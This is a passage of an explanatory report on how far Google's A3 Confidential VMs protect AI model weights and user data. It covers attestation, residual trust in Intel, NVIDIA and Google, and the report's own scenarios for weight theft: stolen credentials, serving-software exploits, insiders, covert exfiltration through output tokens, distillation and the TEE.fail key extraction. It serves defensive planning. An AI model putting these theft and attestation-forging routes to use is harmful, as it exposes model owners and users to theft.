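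Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, could not yet check the CPU and GPU together on Google Cloud, so CENSUS combined the checks by hand. By June 2026, Intel supported combined checks on "certain" cloud providers but did not name them. A draft standard for the results, Xia and Yu's *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (2026), covers Microsoft Azure. A customer of the A3 Confidential VM should therefore test the combined service before relying on it, and be ready to run separate CPU and GPU checks.

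### Google's current limits and Confidential Space

Google's verification service, Google Cloud Attestation, supports only AMD SEV machines when customers use ordinary Confidential VMs, according to Google's September 2026 documentation. This excludes the A3, which uses Intel TDX. Customers can write their own verifier with Google's open-source tools or use Intel's service, which is free on Google Cloud.

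The same documentation lists a fault that can make a sound GPU fail its check, with a mismatch in measurement record 9. Google Cloud says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA. Until then, customers have to fully stop the VM and start it again, because rebooting from inside it does not help. A VM that depends on spare capacity could then wait a long time to restart. Customers who ignore the mismatch would also miss a real change to whatever that record measures.

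Confidential Space includes verification. Its default verifier, Google Cloud Attestation, supports TDX. It checks the machine and issues a token, which the VM presents to whoever holds the data or the key. Customers who do not want Google to verify its own machines can use Intel's service instead.

The token gives less information about the GPU than NVIDIA's own check. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the entry for CC mode "attests to the GPU driver only, not the entire GPU device". A model owner who wants proof of a genuine H100 with approved firmware would probably also need NVIDIA's check.

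### Whom the customer still has to trust

Attestation lets a customer stop trusting most of Google's host software, but several parties remain. Google's own researchers, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), stress in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* that customers can hand the checking to a service but remain responsible for the decision. They have to trust:

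- **Intel**, for the CPU, the TDX module and the certificates. Swidowski and colleagues could not review MCHECK, the code that verifies the platform's configuration, because Intel keeps it closed.
- **NVIDIA**, for the GPU, its closed firmware and software, and the reference values that define an acceptable H100.
- **Google**, for the virtual firmware.
- **The publisher of the operating system**, for the kernel and for the driver signatures that Secure Boot accepts.
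- **Any verification service they use.** CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service during its tests and advises customers to compare every token with the original quote.

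## How far the machine protects model weights and sensitive data

Whether an A3 Confidential VM gives enough protection depends on who needs protection from whom. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes three parties, each guarding against possible theft by the other two. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret, the user wants to keep prompts and answers secret, and the cloud provider wants to assure them that it can't read the weights, prompts or answers.

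### Three uses and what each one needs

In the simplest case, a company runs its own software on Google's hardware. In an example from Young and Lugani, a retailer trains a recommendation system on its customers' purchase histories. The retailer controls both the data and the program, so it only has to keep out Google and anyone who breaks into Google's host. A plain A3 Confidential VM suits this retailer, and also suits a model owner who rents Google's hardware to serve a secret model.

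On a plain A3 Confidential VM, a chatbot provider's own administrators could still read users' prompts, although Young and Lugani suggest that the provider could assure users that nobody else sees what they type. Many services also decrypt the user's connection on an ordinary web server before passing the prompt on. To hide prompts from the provider, the user's device has to check the VM's attestation and encrypt each prompt so that only the VM can decrypt it. Google has released open-source tools for this kind of encryption, according to *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026). Somebody the user trusts also has to read the program's source code and confirm that the VM runs that code, because the program could otherwise save every prompt.

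Hospitals that pool patient records distrust each other as well as the cloud provider, so Confidential Space fits this case best. They still have to agree on what the approved program may output, since a model trained on the records could reproduce parts of them.

Google has published more claims about the A3 Confidential VM than examples of customers using it. In their post on the machine's general availability, Young and Lugani listed four customer uses of Confidential Space, including matching customer lists for Google Ads and joint model training for healthcare and finance. Until then Confidential Space had run only on AMD processors, so these customers almost certainly did not use the H100. The post also quotes three companies, Super Protocol, Anjuna and Modelyo, about the H100 machine. All three sell services built on confidential computing, and none names a client.

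The most concrete example came in November 2025, when Knowles (2025) reported in *Duality & Google Cloud launch confidential AI with GPU power* that Duality, a privacy software company, had run Mistral-7B on the machine with an encrypted document search. Like the Mozilla benchmark, this was a vendor's test. Both are good evidence that the machine can run models of this size, but neither involved a hospital or bank relying on it for daily work.

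### Who could steal a 30-billion-parameter model

Suppose a company serves a model with 30 billion parameters from an A3 Confidential VM. It stores the weights encrypted and releases the key only after attestation. The machine stops some possible thieves but not others:

| Possible thief | Does the machine stop the theft? |
|---|---|
| An administrator of Google's host | Yes, unless the administrator can tamper with the server physically |
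| An attacker who controls the hypervisor | Yes, unless TDX or the GPU has a security flaw |
| Another customer on the same host | Yes, with the same exception |
| Someone with the company's stolen credentials | No |
| An attacker who exploits a flaw in the serving software | No |
| An insider who changes the approved software image | No |
| A user who trains a copy on the model's answers | No |

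An attacker with **stolen credentials** can defeat the protection without attacking the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights, edits the policy that controls the decryption key, and decrypts the weights. A key server outside the cloud account removes this risk, but the owner then has to secure that server and make sure it checks attestation correctly.

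**The serving software** has to accept prompts from strangers. A bug in how it reads them could let an attacker run code inside the VM, where the weights are readable. The hardware would protect the attacker's code just as it protects the company's, and the start-up measurements would stay the same. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping the program small, with few outside components. After fixing a flaw, the company has to stop giving the old version the key. Otherwise, an attacker could start that version, pass attestation and exploit the known flaw.

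A limit on outgoing data can slow down an attacker who gets in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, gives an example of 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. But RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only 4 bits per parameter. A 30-billion-parameter model would then be 15 GB, and copying it would take just over four years.

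A busy public service couldn't use such a low limit anyway. At the 820 tokens per second that Qwen3-30B-A3B reached in the Mozilla benchmark, an attacker who controlled all the output and hid two bytes in each token could extract 15 GB in about three and a half months.

**An insider** cannot secretly change the approved image, because its measurements would differ. But an insider who can change the source code, the build computer or the list of accepted measurements can get a malicious version approved. RAND recommends that at least two people approve sensitive code changes and, for stronger protection, a delay of at least 24 hours so that others can object. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend reproducible builds, so that a second party can check the finished program.

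**Copying a model through its answers**, often called distillation, doesn't require the weights. The thief sends the model many questions and trains another model on its replies. RAND recommends limiting each account's use and looking for suspicious patterns of queries, but the provider can't inspect queries if prompts are hidden from it. A monitoring program could run inside the protected VM, but users would then have to trust that program too.

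### Why the weights need encryption in storage

The VM protects weights only while it is processing them, so the disk or storage service that holds them between runs needs separate protection. In October 2026, Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* disclosed a flaw in Compute Engine, the service that runs Google's VMs, that let a user copy disk data without the required permission. Google had fixed it on 31 August. If a company had encrypted its weights itself and kept the key elsewhere, someone who copied the data would not have been able to read them.

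A thief can still keep the encrypted file and wait for a chance to obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend logging every use of the key and limiting how many copies share it. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine has to load the weights. This is awkward with Spot machines, which may need replacing at any time, and somewhat easier with Flex-start machines, which have fixed run times.

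### What RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic recommended

RAND's report is about frontier models, whose theft could threaten public safety. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and sets out five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although RAND considered it "not production-ready" in mid-2024. From SL4, which is meant to withstand state-backed attackers, RAND calls for it when available, on three conditions:

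1. The TEE has to resist physical attacks, which GPU versions did not do in 2024.
2. The key that encrypts the weights has to be created in the TEE and never leave it.
3. The TEE may run only signed code that somebody has audited, and this code may output only the model's answers.

An A3 Confidential VM does not meet the first condition. The second is hard to meet on a temporary machine because a key that exists only there is lost when the machine is deleted. Customers can partly meet the third with a measured software image, but they cannot audit NVIDIA's closed firmware. RAND's SL3 also rules out keeping weights on hardware shared with other organisations, which is normal for rented VMs. The machine is therefore unsuitable for a model that needs SL4. A specialised model for business use may not need that level if its theft would mainly cost its owner money.

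OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed six security measures. The first was trusted computing for AI chips, which would verify each GPU's identity and keep weights encrypted until they were loaded on an authorised GPU. The others were isolated networks, stronger physical security, audits, AI tools for defence, and research into ways around these measures. OpenAI warned that confidential computing on GPUs was immature and would probably have flaws, as the CPU versions had.

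The A3 Confidential VM provides part of what OpenAI wanted. Its GPU can prove that it is genuine, but the weights are readable in the VM's CPU memory before the driver encrypts them again for the GPU, so a flaw in the VM's software can expose them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote a guide that turns the general idea into a design. The design releases keys much as the CENSUS scheme does, but all the parties can also audit the program's code, and none has to trust another party's build. The guide does not say that Anthropic protects its own models this way.

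Companies have since adopted the technology mainly to keep users' data private. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta run such systems in production, and includes a guess that OpenAI and Anthropic are building them. OpenAI's hardware chief has continued to call for secure execution in processors and AI chips, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. RAND has extended its framework to secrets that hardware protects less well, such as training methods. Someone can pass on a training method in a brief conversation, whereas weights are a file that a company can secure, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

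### Physical attacks and Google's control of the building

Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that attackers with physical access to a server could extract the keys that sign Intel's attestation evidence. The researchers used these keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation for work that ran without any protection. Their equipment was inexpensive, and the Intel machines' security status was fully up to date. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail side-channel attack* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

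Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth-generation Xeons, the type in the A3 Confidential VM, among the affected processors. Intel replied that its technology is still not designed to stop such physical attacks. AMD took the same position and said it did not plan to provide mitigations. A security expert quoted in Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* objected that protection against physical access is "the entire point".

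Because of the chipmakers' position, customers depend on Google's locks, guards and staff rules to prevent physical tampering. They no longer have to trust an administrator who works remotely, but they still have to trust Google and anyone it allows to open a server. A bank that already relies on Google's data centres may find this acceptable. A developer who wants protection from Google, or from a government that could compel Google to act, should not rely on the A3 Confidential VM.

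Even if Google's buildings are secure, an attacker could extract keys from a server elsewhere and use them to imitate a genuine TDX machine. A model owner who checks only the signatures might then send the decryption key to the attacker's computer. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update. They suggest checking that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list.

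*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check the location using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software a computer has started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the customer checks that its records match the TDX evidence. A mismatch means the two came from different machines. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX. Google's newer option of listing its TDX hosts in a public register serves a similar purpose, if it works on the A3.

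Both methods can expose an impostor outside Google, but neither can stop Google from attacking its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain from such an attack. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary commercial secrets but less so for a model that a state badly wants.

### Firmware flaws disclosed in 2026

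Flaws in TDX can let a hostile host break the protection without opening the server. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for Confidential VMs disclosed two sets in 2026 and rated both as high severity:

- **10 February:** The flaws could leak information, give an attacker more privileges or interrupt service. An attacker generally needed privileged access to the system.
- **11 August:** The flaws could let someone with control of the host bypass attestation checks, read restricted registers or decrypt protected memory. They affected all Google's Confidential VMs that use TDX, which includes the A3.

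Google's release notes described both sets of flaws as "being addressed", but the bulletins state that Google has applied the fixes to its servers. Customers needed to act on the August flaws only if Google contacted them separately.

In a review published in February 2026, Swidowski and colleagues at Google also reported five serious flaws. One let a hypervisor take over a confidential VM completely, and four could leak memory from the TDX module. Intel fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. The review covered a version of the module that had grown by almost 35,000 lines of code, partly to support live migration, which the A3 Confidential VM cannot use.

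A company can guard against known flaws by refusing keys to hosts with outdated versions, but this doesn't help if someone has already copied its weights. Anyone with a very valuable model therefore has to allow for undisclosed flaws.

### Checking compliance with AI rules

Attestation might also help a regulator check a developer's claims without seeing the model. If a rule required developers to run an agreed safety test, a developer could run it in an A3 Confidential VM and have the test program add the result and a hash of the weights to the signed evidence. If the regulator had approved the program and its measurements, it could then confirm which test ran on which weights.

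For broader agreements on AI, the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that verify compliance and enforce some rules automatically, while keeping private information private. Countries that distrust each other would have to be able to audit the whole design, and it would have to resist tampering even by states. The A3 Confidential VM has closed firmware, and its makers exclude physical attacks from the threats it is designed to resist.

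The A3 Confidential VM also lacks functions that a limit on AI training would require. Its evidence covers only one machine, so a regulator could not use it to add up all the computing that a developer had done. It also cannot show what happens on machines that produce no evidence, so a developer could run the required test on an A3 Confidential VM and train a prohibited model on ordinary GPUs elsewhere.

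The machine does not restrict what a customer runs. Another party can withhold data or a key from a program it has not approved, but a developer with its own data and weights does not need either from anyone else. Confidential computing could make rules harder to enforce, because it would prevent Google from looking inside the VM to see whether a customer was breaking them.
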